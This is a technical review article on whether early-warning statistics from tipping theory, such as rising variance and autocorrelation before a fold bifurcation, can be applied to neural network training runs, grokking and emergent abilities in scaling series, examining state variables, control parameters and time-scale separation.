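# Whether neural network training runs and scaling series meet the slow-driver assumptions of tipping theory

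## What tipping theory assumes about a system

Tipping theory is the part of dynamical systems theory that deals with abrupt changes under slowly changing conditions, such as a clear lake turning green with algae, a grassland becoming desert, or an ocean current stopping. Ecologists and climate scientists use it to explain these changes and to look for advance signs of them. Near the threshold for such a change, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Slower recovery shows up in ordinary data as larger fluctuations (higher variance) and a closer resemblance between successive measurements (higher autocorrelation). Researchers call such a quantity an early-warning statistic when they read a trend in it as a sign of slowing down.

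*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews three careful experiments that support the approach. Autocorrelation rose in yeast cultures brought close to collapse and in cyanobacteria under light stress, and warning signals appeared in a lake to which ecologists had added a predator, with a neighbouring lake as the control. In each case the experimenters already had grounds to expect a threshold of the right type. The case for the approach is weaker in climate research. Several recent studies report warning signals in records of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) points out that these studies assume the type of threshold, and that researchers cannot easily validate the method on earlier events of the same sort.

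Neural networks also change abruptly during training, and researchers have started to test whether statistics built for lakes and climate records can warn of those changes. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a geometric measure spiked before a sudden gain in accuracy in 11 of its 13 training runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied a network trained to resist deliberately distorted images. Its accuracy under attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, and none of the once-per-pass statistics that Pan tried rose consistently beforehand. Even repeated successes would not show that a network slows down before a jump, because a quantity can change beforehand for other reasons. Tipping theory gives a reason to expect a warning signal, but only in systems that meet its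 assumptions. Most of those assumptions already appear in the simplest equation with a tipping point.

### The fold

The equation is

dX = −(X² + λ) dt + σ dW.

X is the state variable, which fluctuates around an equilibrium and jumps at the transition. In a shallow lake, it might be the amount of submerged vegetation. λ is the control parameter, whose change can remove or destabilise the equilibrium. In the lake, it is the concentration of nutrients. The last term is the noise, which in the lake comes from weather and other small disturbances. dW is a random increment that is independent from one instant to the next, and σ sets its size.

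Without noise, and with λ held at a negative value, X stops moving where X² = −λ, which happens at +√|λ| and −√|λ|. Near the upper point, X = √|λ| + u with u small. Then −(X² + λ) equals −2√|λ|u − u², and dropping the u² term gives du/dt = −2√|λ|u. The displacement u therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√|λ|, called the recovery rate. Its inverse is the relaxation time, the time a displacement takes to shrink by a factor of e. Near the lower point the sign is reversed and displacements grow, so that point is unstable, and once X falls below it, X does not come back.

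As λ rises towards zero the two points approach each other, and at λ = 0 they meet and disappear. This is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. When λ is above zero, the right-hand side is negative everywhere and X decreases without bound. In a real system, X would move to some distant equilibrium that this local equation leaves out.

Now put the noise back. Write α for the recovery rate. Near the stable point the displacement follows du = −αu dt + σdW, and its variance V follows dV/dt = −2αV + σ². Recovery drains variance in proportion to V while the noise supplies it at a constant rate, and the two balance at V = σ²/(2α). With α = 2√|λ| this gives

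variance = σ²/(4√|λ|).

The autocorrelation needs one more step. Later noise averages out to zero, so a displacement of u now leaves an expected displacement of u·exp(−αΔ) after a time Δ. Two measurements a time Δ apart therefore have the correlation exp(−2√|λ|Δ), and if the measurements are one time unit apart,

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−2√|λ|).

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses the same expressions as a starting point for harder cases. The illustrative values below come from the formulas, with one time unit between measurements.

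| λ | Recovery rate | Relaxation time | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25σ² | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25σ² | 0.67 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5σ² | 0.82 |

Between λ = −1 and λ = −0.01, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. Most of the rise in variance comes late. Three quarters of the way to the threshold, the variance has only doubled. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use a rise of 50% above the level at λ = −0.5 as their example of a detectable signal. By the formula, the variance reaches that level at about λ = −0.22, when the system has covered more than half the distance to the threshold. This is the best case, because detection comes closer to the threshold when the measurement mixes in other, stable directions of the system.

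The variance also rises if the noise strength σ increases, even when the equilibrium is as stable as before. The autocorrelation in this equation doesn't depend on σ, but it does depend on the time between measurements. If measurements are ten time units apart, the same approach raises the autocorrelation from almost zero to 0.14. If they are a hundredth of a unit apart, it rises from 0.98 to 0.998, a difference few data sets could resolve.

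How the recovery rate falls near a threshold depends on the type of bifurcation. *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) calculates that the rate falls as the square root of the distance to the threshold for the fold, but in direct proportion to that distance for the Hopf, pitchfork and transcritical bifurcations, three other standard ways in which an equilibrium loses stability. Some abrupt shifts give no such signal. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of prey under predation in which the variance falls before the population collapses, and another in which variance and autocorrelation both rise although the population declines smoothly and there is no bifurcation. The presence or absence of a rising trend therefore doesn't settle whether a jump is coming.

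### Letting the control parameter move

The derivation held λ still. In practice λ moves, or there would be no transition to predict, and the formulas carry over only if it moves slowly. Kuehn makes this precise with a pair of equations:

x′ = f(x, y)
y′ = εg(x, y), with ε positive and much smaller than 1.

Here x is the state variable and y is the control parameter, which plays the role of λ above. The small number ε makes y change slowly. When ε = 0, y is constant and the system's equilibria are the points where f(x, y) = 0. The equilibria for all values of y form a curve (a surface in higher dimensions) called the critical manifold. Where the manifold is attracting, each small displacement of x decays at a definite rate. At a bifurcation, at least one of these rates reaches zero.

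Kuehn defines a critical transition as a point of that last kind at which, in the limit of ever smaller ε, a trajectory can arrive slowly along an attracting stretch and leave in fast motion. This is stricter than the everyday idea of a sudden change, because the system must move slowly along a stable equilibrium before it jumps. Warning statistics are calculated from data collected during this slow approach. The fold and transcritical bifurcations meet the definition, as do the subcritical Hopf and pitchfork bifurcations, in which there is no nearby stable state for the system to settle into. The supercritical Hopf bifurcation does not, because a small stable oscillation replaces the equilibrium and the system doesn't jump.

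How slow is slow enough? Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen answer with an ordering of three time scales:

τ(noise) ≪ τ(state) ≪ τ(control).

τ(noise) is the time over which the fast fluctuations stay correlated with themselves, τ(state) the same for the state variable, and τ(control) the time the control parameter would need, at its present speed, to reach the threshold. If the noise is much faster than the state, it acts like the independent shocks dW in the equation. If the state is much faster than the control parameter, the system is quasi-stationary: a short stretch of data looks like a sample from a fixed equilibrium, and its variance and autocorrelation are close to the values that the formulas give for the current λ. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) likewise lists well-separated time scales and low-amplitude noise as conditions for this kind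 of warning.

The timescales of the state and the control parameter become less separated near the threshold, because the relaxation time lengthens while the time left shortens. Lohmann simulates the fold with λ rising from −1 to 1 in 15 time units. In that set-up, used here as an illustration, the threshold is initially 7.5 units away and the relaxation time is 0.5, a ratio of 15. The two times become equal at about λ = −0.16, and after that the state can no longer keep up with its equilibrium. The state also jumps somewhat after λ = 0, a delay that is well known in the theory. To keep the ratio at ten or more until λ = −0.01, where the relaxation time is 5, λ would have to move at 0.0002 per time unit or more slowly. The approach from −1 would then take almost 5,000 time units, compared with fewer than eight in the simulation. The tenfold rise in the table applies to a driver that slow.

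However, a slower driver also gives noise more time to push the state over the edge early. Kuehn treats the fold as a valley with a barrier of height H = (4/3)|λ|^(3/2) between the stable and the unstable point. The typical wait for an escape grows like exp(2H/σ²), where σ is the noise strength. With σ = 0.1, for example, the exponent is about 267 at λ = −1, which makes escape practically impossible, but only about 0.27 at λ = −0.01, where the barrier hardly delays escape. For a fold with a steady driver of speed ε, Kuehn cites an earlier result that early jumps are very unlikely if σ is much smaller than √ε and very likely if it is much larger. Avoiding early jumps with a slower driver therefore requires weaker noise, so an argument that a system changes slowly enough must also compare the driver's speed with the noise.

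*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping at a bifurcation from two kinds that don't need one. Noise can push the state out of an equilibrium that is still stable, or a control parameter can change so fast that the state fails to track an equilibrium that never disappears. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) describes the fast kind as having a critical rate of change, though the parameter need not have a critical level.

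### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. This happens in steps. At each step the training program draws a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, works out in which direction the loss on that sample falls most steeply, and moves the weights a little way in that direction:

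w ← w − η∇L(w).

∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move at each step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into these moves, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. Each minibatch is a different sample of the data, so its gradient differs somewhat from the gradient on the full data. This sampling error is the natural candidate for the noise. Larger minibatches reduce it, and a higher learning rate increases its effect on the weights.

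Two common additions change the rule. With momentum, the weights follow a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient still affects the weights several steps later. With weight decay, every step also shrinks all the weights by a small fraction. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes this effect as a sustained pressure towards smaller weights. A constant pressure is different from the slowly changing parameter that tipping theory calls a slow driver, though the two sound similar.

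Training time comes in whole steps, so the theory needs a small adjustment. In continuous time, an equilibrium loses stability when a recovery rate reaches zero. In discrete time, it loses stability when an eigenvalue of the linearised system reaches 1 in absolute value (Lade and Gross, 2011, *Early warning signals for critical transitions*). For a single variable, the eigenvalue is the factor *a* in "next displacement = *a* × present displacement + noise", and *a* is also the lag-1 autocorrelation. If *a* rises towards 1, the autocorrelation rises as it does before a fold. If *a* instead falls towards −1, displacements overshoot and change sign at every step, and the autocorrelation falls as the system approaches instability. This second route to instability cannot occur in the continuous equation for a single variable.

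A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step of training. Researchers compute most statistics about a run from its checkpoints, or from a log of quantities such as the loss, so the spacing of these records limits what they can detect. Pan's collapse looks sudden when measured once per epoch. Pan repeated the training with a checkpoint every 25 minibatches and found that the collapse took 75 minibatches. Measured every 50 minibatches, the agreement between two directions of attack on the network declined over the 200 to 300 minibatches before the collapse.

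Grokking is the best-known abrupt change in training. The network first fits its training data almost perfectly but does no better than chance on test data. Much later, its test accuracy jumps to a perfect score (Wang, 2026, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*). Researchers mostly observe grokking on small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition.

A scaling series is a set of models trained with increasing size, data or compute. Abrupt jumps also occur in these series, in abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. If size is treated as the control parameter, "slow" has no obvious meaning, because each model comes from a separate run and no state relaxes from one model to the next.

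### The assumptions to check

Anyone who applies these statistics to a training run, or who wants to judge somebody else's attempt, has six things to establish.

1. A suitable state variable. It has to fluctuate around an equilibrium and take part in the jump. The training loss is the obvious choice because every run records it, and it can be the wrong one. Along the path from the resistant to the collapsed network, Pan found that the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level while resistance to attack fell by 69 to 77%. Choosing the variable after the event is risky too, since with enough candidates and filters one can nearly always find a signal in a transition that has already happened.

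2. An identifiable control parameter. In the lake experiment the ecologists knew what they were changing. In a training run with constant settings nobody is turning anything, and the driver, if there is one, has to come from within. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) proposes the overall size of the weights for grokking. The difficulty is that the weights are also the state.

3. Slow change. This is a comparison of two times, so it requires an estimate of the relaxation time in steps. A learning rate that falls over 10,000 steps is a slow driver for a quantity that recovers in 50 and a fast one for a quantity that needs 20,000.

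4. A nearby equilibrium. Without a restoring force there is no recovery rate to decline. Pan argues that the training loss exerts almost no force along the direction of the collapse, so that gradient noise moves the weights along it as in a random walk. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, and a plot of it would look much like a warning signal with no threshold behind it.

5. Small and steady noise. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) counts spurious slowing down under changing, correlated noise among the documented failures of the method. Changes in noise can hide a signal as well: by the fold formula, halving σ cancels the effect on the variance of a sixteenfold fall in |λ|. Even steady noise can be too strong. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking itself to escape by noise,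 with a strength proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, and if that is right the old equilibrium need not weaken at all before the jump.

6. Enough samples. Each estimate of variance or autocorrelation needs many measurements from a stretch so short that the control parameter hardly moves within it. Lade and Gross show what happens otherwise. In a simulated fishery with a single observation per year, the variance rose only during or after the collapse.

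## Choosing the state variable in a training run

The natural candidates for the state variable in a training run are the full weight vector, the training loss, the test accuracy, and measures of the network's internal representations, which are the patterns of activity that inputs produce in its hidden layers. The state variable needs an equilibrium to fluctuate around. It must also be sensitive to the critical direction, the combination of weights along which the equilibrium is losing stability, because a fold weakens the pull back to equilibrium only in that direction.

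### The weight vector and the masking problem

The weight vector is the state in the strictest sense, because the optimizer updates it, and it contains the critical direction, whichever direction that is. It is less clear that the weights have an equilibrium. They move a long way during training, and even after the loss levels off they can keep drifting along directions in which the loss hardly changes, as in the random walk in Pan's runs. Some combinations of weights may have settled while others are still drifting.

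To plot a variance, a researcher also has to reduce the vector to a single number, such as its length or its distance from the starting point. Nearly any such number mixes the critical direction with stable ones. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out what the mixing costs. They take a measurement Z = cos(θ)X + sin(θ)Y, where X follows the fold equation, Y fluctuates around an equilibrium that never weakens, and θ is the angle between the measured and the critical direction. X and Y are independent, so their contributions to the variance add:

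Var(Z) = σ_X²/(4√|λ|) + σ_Y²/(2β).

β is the recovery rate of Y. σ_X and σ_Y are the two noise strengths as they reach the measurement, that is, after multiplication by cos θ and sin θ. The first term grows without bound as λ approaches zero, while the second stays constant. Unless θ is exactly 90 degrees, the variance therefore rises eventually, but it may rise too late to be of use.

This example uses the same starting point and alarm level as the earlier one for the fold alone (λ = −0.5 and a 50% rise in variance), with σ_X = 1 and β = 1. Without Y, the variance starts at 0.354 and the alarm goes off 56% of the way to the threshold. With σ_Y = 10, Y adds a constant 50. The total variance then starts at 50.35 and the alarm level is 75.53, so X's contribution has to grow about 72-fold, from 0.354 to 25.53. It varies as the inverse square root of |λ|, so |λ| has to shrink by a factor of about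 5,200.

| σ_Y | Share of Y in the starting variance | Distance covered when the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% |
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.98% |

Only the ratio of the two noise strengths matters here, so σ_X = 0.01 and σ_Y = 0.1 give the same last row. Even with noise that weak, the barrier between the stable and unstable points has almost vanished by then (the exponent in the escape formula is about 0.025), and the state would probably have jumped before the alarm. Autocorrelation does no better. Between λ = −0.5 and λ = −0.01, the lag-1 autocorrelation of X alone rises from 0.24 to 0.82, but that of the mixture with σ_Y = 10 rises only from 0.37 to 0.39.

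Masking also makes the system seem further from tipping than it is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this happens whenever an observer mistakes Z for X. In the illustration with σ_Y = 10, the observer would infer from the variance that half the distance to the threshold remains when 0.03% of it does.

In a network with millions of weights, the many stable directions can mask the critical one far more than a single stable direction could. Suppose that a million stable directions and the critical one all fluctuate equally at the start, and that the measurement weights them equally. The critical direction's contribution would then have to grow about 500,000-fold to raise the total by half, and by that point only four trillionths of the original distance to the tipping point would remain. Real networks don't spread their fluctuations so evenly, and the critical direction might be a noisy one,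 but that can't be assumed without checking.

Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024), in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*, are more optimistic about measuring without knowing the critical axis. They argue that a rise in variance along that axis will very likely appear in most measurements of the full system. But they warn that a measurement at right angles to the critical dynamics can miss the approach to the bifurcation entirely, and that high-dimensional systems may have large regions with no signal. They simulated a fluid about to shed vortices behind a cylinder and ran a warning detector separately at each location. The detector responded in a tapering region downstream, but for horizontal flow it gave no warning in a narrow cleft directly behind the cylinder. The size of the obstacle helps a researcher guess where to measure a fluid, but there is no comparable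 guide for choosing among individual weights.

### Projecting onto a known direction

The critical direction is hard to find. If it were known, the remedy would be to record the dot product of the weights with b, a unit vector along that direction, at every training step. This would require storing only one number per step and would leave out every direction perpendicular to b.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) illustrates the work involved. Its method, POLCA, splits the change in loss between successive checkpoints into contributions from movement along chosen directions. At each checkpoint, the method computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and adds the directions of highest curvature to a growing set. It then discards any direction along which movement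 did not lower the loss between the first checkpoint and the last, since this indicates that the weights merely oscillate along it.

That procedure works for finding out afterwards what a network learned and when, but it would need two changes to give a warning. Its filter uses the complete run, so it cannot be applied before the jump. It also looks for high curvature, which is the wrong criterion ahead of a fold. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the recovery rate along a direction is proportional to its curvature, so the directions of highest curvature recover fastest, while the curvature of the critical direction falls to zero. (The sharpest directions are the ones to track for the discrete-time instability in which displacements overshoot and change sign.) Trained networks tend to have many directions of low curvature, most of them flat throughout the run, so low curvature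 alone does not identify the critical direction.

Taking b from an earlier run may not work, because hidden units can swap places without changing what a network computes, so a different random seed may put the same mechanism on different weights. Rewinding a single run looks more workable. A researcher could take b as the difference between the weights before and after a jump, retrain from an earlier checkpoint with the data in a different order, and check whether fluctuations along b slow down before the jump recurs. This would test the theory but would not forecast anything, and it could still fail if the path from the old state to the new one is strongly curved.

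### Training loss

The training loss has a plausible equilibrium only after it has stopped falling. Before that, the trend itself produces variance and autocorrelation. The logged loss also usually comes from a different minibatch at each step, so part of its scatter reflects differences in batch difficulty rather than changes in the network.

A less obvious weakness appears in a short calculation. Near a minimum, a displacement u along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hu². If u recovers at the rate h under noise of strength σ, its variance is σ²/(2h), so its average contribution to the loss is

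½h × σ²/(2h) = σ²/4.

As the curvature h falls, the displacements get larger, but a displacement of a given size adds proportionally less to the loss, so h cancels and the average loss doesn't change. For Gaussian fluctuations, the variance of this direction's contribution to the loss is σ⁴/8, which doesn't depend on h either. Under these assumptions, variance, the most popular warning statistic, gives no warning when applied to the loss, the most widely logged quantity, until the quadratic approximation breaks down close to the threshold. The autocorrelation of the loss still rises, but all the other directions dilute the increase. Real minibatch noise may change in strength as the curvature changes, so the cancellation won't be exact, but it agrees with the small change in training loss that Pan found along the path to collapse.

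Averaging over data also hides changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that many abrupt improvements at different times add up to a smooth curve. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples by the shape of their individual loss curves and recovered the digit positions. When they also split the loss by direction, they found a group of examples that require carrying a digit. The loss on a chosen subset of examples is therefore a better candidate for the state variable than the total loss, provided the subset is chosen before the jump.

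### Test accuracy and jumps made by the score

Grokking is defined by a jump in test accuracy, but before the jump test accuracy is nearly useless as a state variable. A network can change a good deal internally while its answers stay at chance level, so flat test accuracy at that level is not evidence of a restoring force.

Scores of this kind can also create a jump. Suppose a task requires ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), and an answer earns credit only if all ten are correct. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is p¹⁰. As per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60, while the expected number of wrong tokens halves at each step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5.

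The same score can also produce a false warning, which matters more here. A small change in p changes the score by 10p⁹ times as much, a factor of 1.3 at p = 0.80 and 6.3 at p = 0.95. If p fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.01 throughout, the standard deviation of the score grows from about 0.013 to 0.063 and its variance grows 22-fold, even though nothing has slowed down. The autocorrelation hardly changes in this example, because multiplying all the fluctuations by the same factor does not affect it. A large rise in variance without any rise in autocorrelation therefore suggests that the warning may be false.

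### The dispute over emergent abilities

The power-of-ten arithmetic comes from a longer dispute about language models of increasing size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give a well-known case in which accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

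Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from the choice of metric. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size and derived the exact-match score as above, while acknowledging that tokens are not independent. They then rescored the outputs of GPT-3 models on arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens need correcting, and the jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that is either 0 or 1. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics.

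The claim is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes, it concerns predictability, and it doesn't rule out all-or-nothing scores where a user needs the whole answer to be right. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724, the answer 2724 is only one edit away but is wrong by 7,000. They also note that Wei and colleagues saw a sharp rise even with partial credit on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic script.

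A stronger reply uses pre-training loss as the horizontal axis. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, plotted scores this way for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved. This held for accuracy, for the probability assigned to the correct answer, and for the Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities. The paper calls the threshold a "tipping point" in the everyday sense. A bend in a curve of score against loss doesn't establish that an equilibrium disappeared. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) offers another explanation for such bends in multiple-choice tasks. Scores on easy and hard questions can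 follow opposite trends that cancel in the total, which produces a flat stretch before the rise.

More recent experiments make it hard to argue that all jumps are artefacts. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much the model memorised as either model size or the share of biographies increased. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, which is continuous.

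Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task with 200 seeds at each size, runs at many sizes split into those that could handle longer numbers than those in training and those that could not. The groups remained separate when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token. They also took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values 80 times, and trained it further each time on text containing 10% multiple-choice questions. The distribution of loss on such questions across seeds again had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). These runs were partial restarts of one trained model, so they are weaker evidence about full training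 runs.

Of these results, Zhao and colleagues' bears most directly on the choice of a state variable. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same seeds had a single smooth peak, so loss could not have distinguished the two groups. However, we would expect two groups of finished runs if there were two stable states, but also if an early accident sent runs down different paths. The share of successful runs also mostly changed gradually with size, even where the most common outcome jumped.

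Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, found only gradual curves on twelve benchmarks across thousands of publicly listed models. That result is weaker evidence against jumps than it appears, because pooling model families with different thresholds would smooth out a jump in each of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. For tipping theory, the method matters more than the outcome, because a jump that disappears under a continuous score needs no bifurcation to explain it, while one that survives may or may not involve one.

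### Measures of internal representations

A measure based on the mechanism that produces the new ability is the most promising candidate for a sensitive state variable, because it comes closest to the critical direction. Grokking research has proposed several such measures, including a spectral order parameter, from a study of networks of different sizes, and the commutator defect, which compares the results of taking two gradient steps in either order. Berti and colleagues report a similar requirement from complexity science. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want anyone who claims emergence to identify a small set of internal variables, of the kind tipping theory needs, that predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights.

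The assumption most likely to fail is that the state variable fluctuates around an equilibrium. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes grokking as a possible delayed readout of slow internal change, and recommends looking for measures of progress that move before the visible jump. A measure that climbs steadily through the whole plateau is not fluctuating around an equilibrium. It may help predict the jump, and may even be the slow driver, but its variance can't be used to infer recovery unless the drift can be separated from the fluctuations. Researchers also tend to find such measures by analyzing the internals of a network that has already made the jump, which makes it easy to select one that happened to move early.

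### Criteria for an acceptable state variable

The most direct way to check whether a candidate has an equilibrium is to disturb the network. A researcher copies a checkpoint, shifts the copy's weights slightly in a direction that changes the candidate, and continues both runs with identical minibatches. If the candidate has an equilibrium, the difference between the runs should shrink, and the rate at which it shrinks gives the relaxation time. If the difference persists or wanders, there is no recovery to measure with variance and autocorrelation.

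The candidate state variable must also be continuous, change at the jump, and be able to rise or fall before it. For language tasks, the log-probability of the correct answer is usually safer than accuracy, and separate curves for easy and hard questions are safer than their average. Using the same questions throughout keeps differences between batches from adding to the fluctuations.

Linking a candidate state variable to the transition requires more evidence than that both change at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists interventions that can provide it, such as disabling part of the network or transplanting activity from one run of the model into another. If changing the candidate doesn't affect whether or when the transition happens, the candidate probably isn't part of the cause.

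If a state variable is meant to warn of a jump, researchers must fix its full definition, including any projection, choice of layer and filter, before they see the data that will test it. Someone who picks the best of fifty internal measures after the jump should report all fifty and test the chosen one on new runs, including some that never jump.

A flat variance curve calls for as much caution as a rising one. Claiming that a run is safe would require estimating how much of the measured variance comes from the critical direction, and there is no obvious way to do that for the training loss or the length of the weight vector.

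## Finding the control parameter in a training run

The control parameter in the lake is the nutrient concentration, which comes from outside and which an ecologist can change without touching the vegetation. A training run has three kinds of candidate. The first is settings that people choose, such as the learning-rate schedule and the mixture of training data, and only this kind resembles the nutrients. The second is quantities that training itself changes, such as the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights) and the weight norm (the length of the weight vector). The third is training time, which many plots put on the horizontal axis in place of a driver that nobody has identified.

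### Outside settings

An external setting, such as the learning rate, is the easiest control parameter to defend because its value is recorded and doesn't depend on what the network does. It must also be able to remove an equilibrium, and the learning rate can do this only in the limited sense of making a minimum unstable. Under plain gradient descent on the full data, weights with zero gradient stay where they are at every learning rate η, so changing η can't cause a fold, in which two equilibria meet and disappear. The instability comes from overshooting. Each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so displacements grow once ηh exceeds 2. A schedule that lowers the learning rate moves the run away from this instability, but small displacements then take more steps to decay. Slower recovery during such a schedule may therefore be due to the schedule alone.

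The data mixture is a better candidate for the control parameter of a fold because it changes the loss function. If the share of one data source rises gradually, a minimum can shift, flatten and vanish. The strength of weight decay can have a similar effect, since the gradient has to balance it. Neither can be the slow driver behind a jump in a run that keeps both constant. The fraction of the data used for training is a related candidate, but researchers vary it between runs.

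### Quantities that training moves

In Kuehn's pair of equations, the control parameter y follows y′ = εg(x, y). Because g can depend on the state x, the theory applies even when the state influences the control parameter, provided that the parameter changes slowly. Kuehn mostly sets g = 1 to simplify the argument, which makes y drift at a constant rate whatever the state. He adds that it is enough for g to stay above some positive constant near the bifurcation.

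That condition guarantees that the control parameter reaches the threshold, and a driver that depends on the state can violate it. While the system follows its equilibrium, x is close to some value h(y), so y drifts at the rate εg(h(y), y). If this rate falls to zero before y reaches the threshold, y stops there. Suppose λ in the fold equation climbs from −1 but stalls at −0.04. According to the earlier table, the variance rises fivefold and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.67, and then both level off. These rises reflect real slowing down, but no transition follows. The weight norm could easily behave like this, because weight decay tends to bring it to a level where the shrinkage balances the effect of the gradient.

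When a driver depends on the state, the researcher also can't vary it independently, the way an ecologist can vary nutrients. Nobody can raise the weight norm without changing the weights, because it is a function of them. The same is true of the sharpness, which in many runs rises until it reaches the stability limit set by the learning rate. If such a quantity changes just before a jump, it may have caused the jump, the early stages of the jump may have changed it, or something else in the weights may have caused both. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from a recording of a single undisturbed run.

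### Weights as state and weights as parameters

Machine learning researchers call a network's weights its parameters, but in tipping theory applied to training, they would be the state. Both terms are right because they describe the weights' role in different processes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three processes in a language model, which it calls clocks. The forward pass carries each token's representation through the layers. Training updates the weights one optimizer step at a time. Generation produces text token by token and feeds each new token back in as input.

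The weights are the optimizer's state, but they are fixed parameters for the forward pass and for generation. Training changes them slightly at each step, by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so Farid treats training as the slow variable and the other two processes as fast dynamics at frozen weights. The weights can be the control parameter for a jump in the network's own activity, but if the jump is in the weights themselves, the control parameter has to be something else.

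For jumps in activity, the slow-driver assumption is unusually easy to satisfy. A researcher can load a checkpoint, keep the weights fixed and record the activity for as long as necessary, so the control parameter doesn't change during the measurement. The fluctuations have to be measured from that recording, not from the step-to-step variance of the training loss, which describes the optimizer. There also has to be enough activity to record. Farid points out that a forward pass has only 6 to about 100 layers, too few for concepts such as attractors to apply without modification. Recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, and text generation are more suitable.

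Farid notes that the statistics of the data may change during a run, and that learning-rate schedules change the rule that updates the weights. Anyone who attributes a transition to the slow drift of the weights should first check that neither the data nor the schedule changed at about the same time. The separation between fast and slow processes can also break down. Within a single forward pass, some models imitate steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, which is one account of in-context learning. And when developers train a model on text it generated itself, the fast process of generating text drives the slow change in the weights.

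### An abrupt improvement without a bifurcation

Recurrent networks that learn working-memory tasks often show a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain one form of this with the equation

κ′ = r + κ².

Here κ describes the network's activity, and r is a quantity that training adjusts. With X = −κ and λ = r, this is the fold equation without noise, so the equilibria disappear when r rises above zero. If r is positive but small, activity still lingers near where the equilibria met, and this remnant is called a ghost. Starting from κ = 0, the solution is √r·tan(√r·t), which grows without bound as t approaches π/(2√r), so a smaller r gives a longer pause.

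The task was to keep an output off until time T and then switch it on. The best value of r makes the pause last exactly T, which gives r* = π²/(4T²). In a simulation with T = 100, Dinc and colleagues started r at 10r* and trained it by gradient descent. The loss dropped abruptly around epoch 1,500, but r stayed positive throughout, so there was no bifurcation.

The shape of the loss function explains the drop, which is not a tipping point because there was never an equilibrium for the system to leave. For r above r*, the loss as a fraction of T is 1 − √(r*/r), and its slope is about 32 times smaller at 10r* than near r*. If we treat the updates as continuous and use the learning rate of that simulation, r takes about 1,540 epochs to go from 10r* to r*. The loss falls from 0.68 to 0.5 in the first 90% of that time and from 0.5 to zero in the last 10%.

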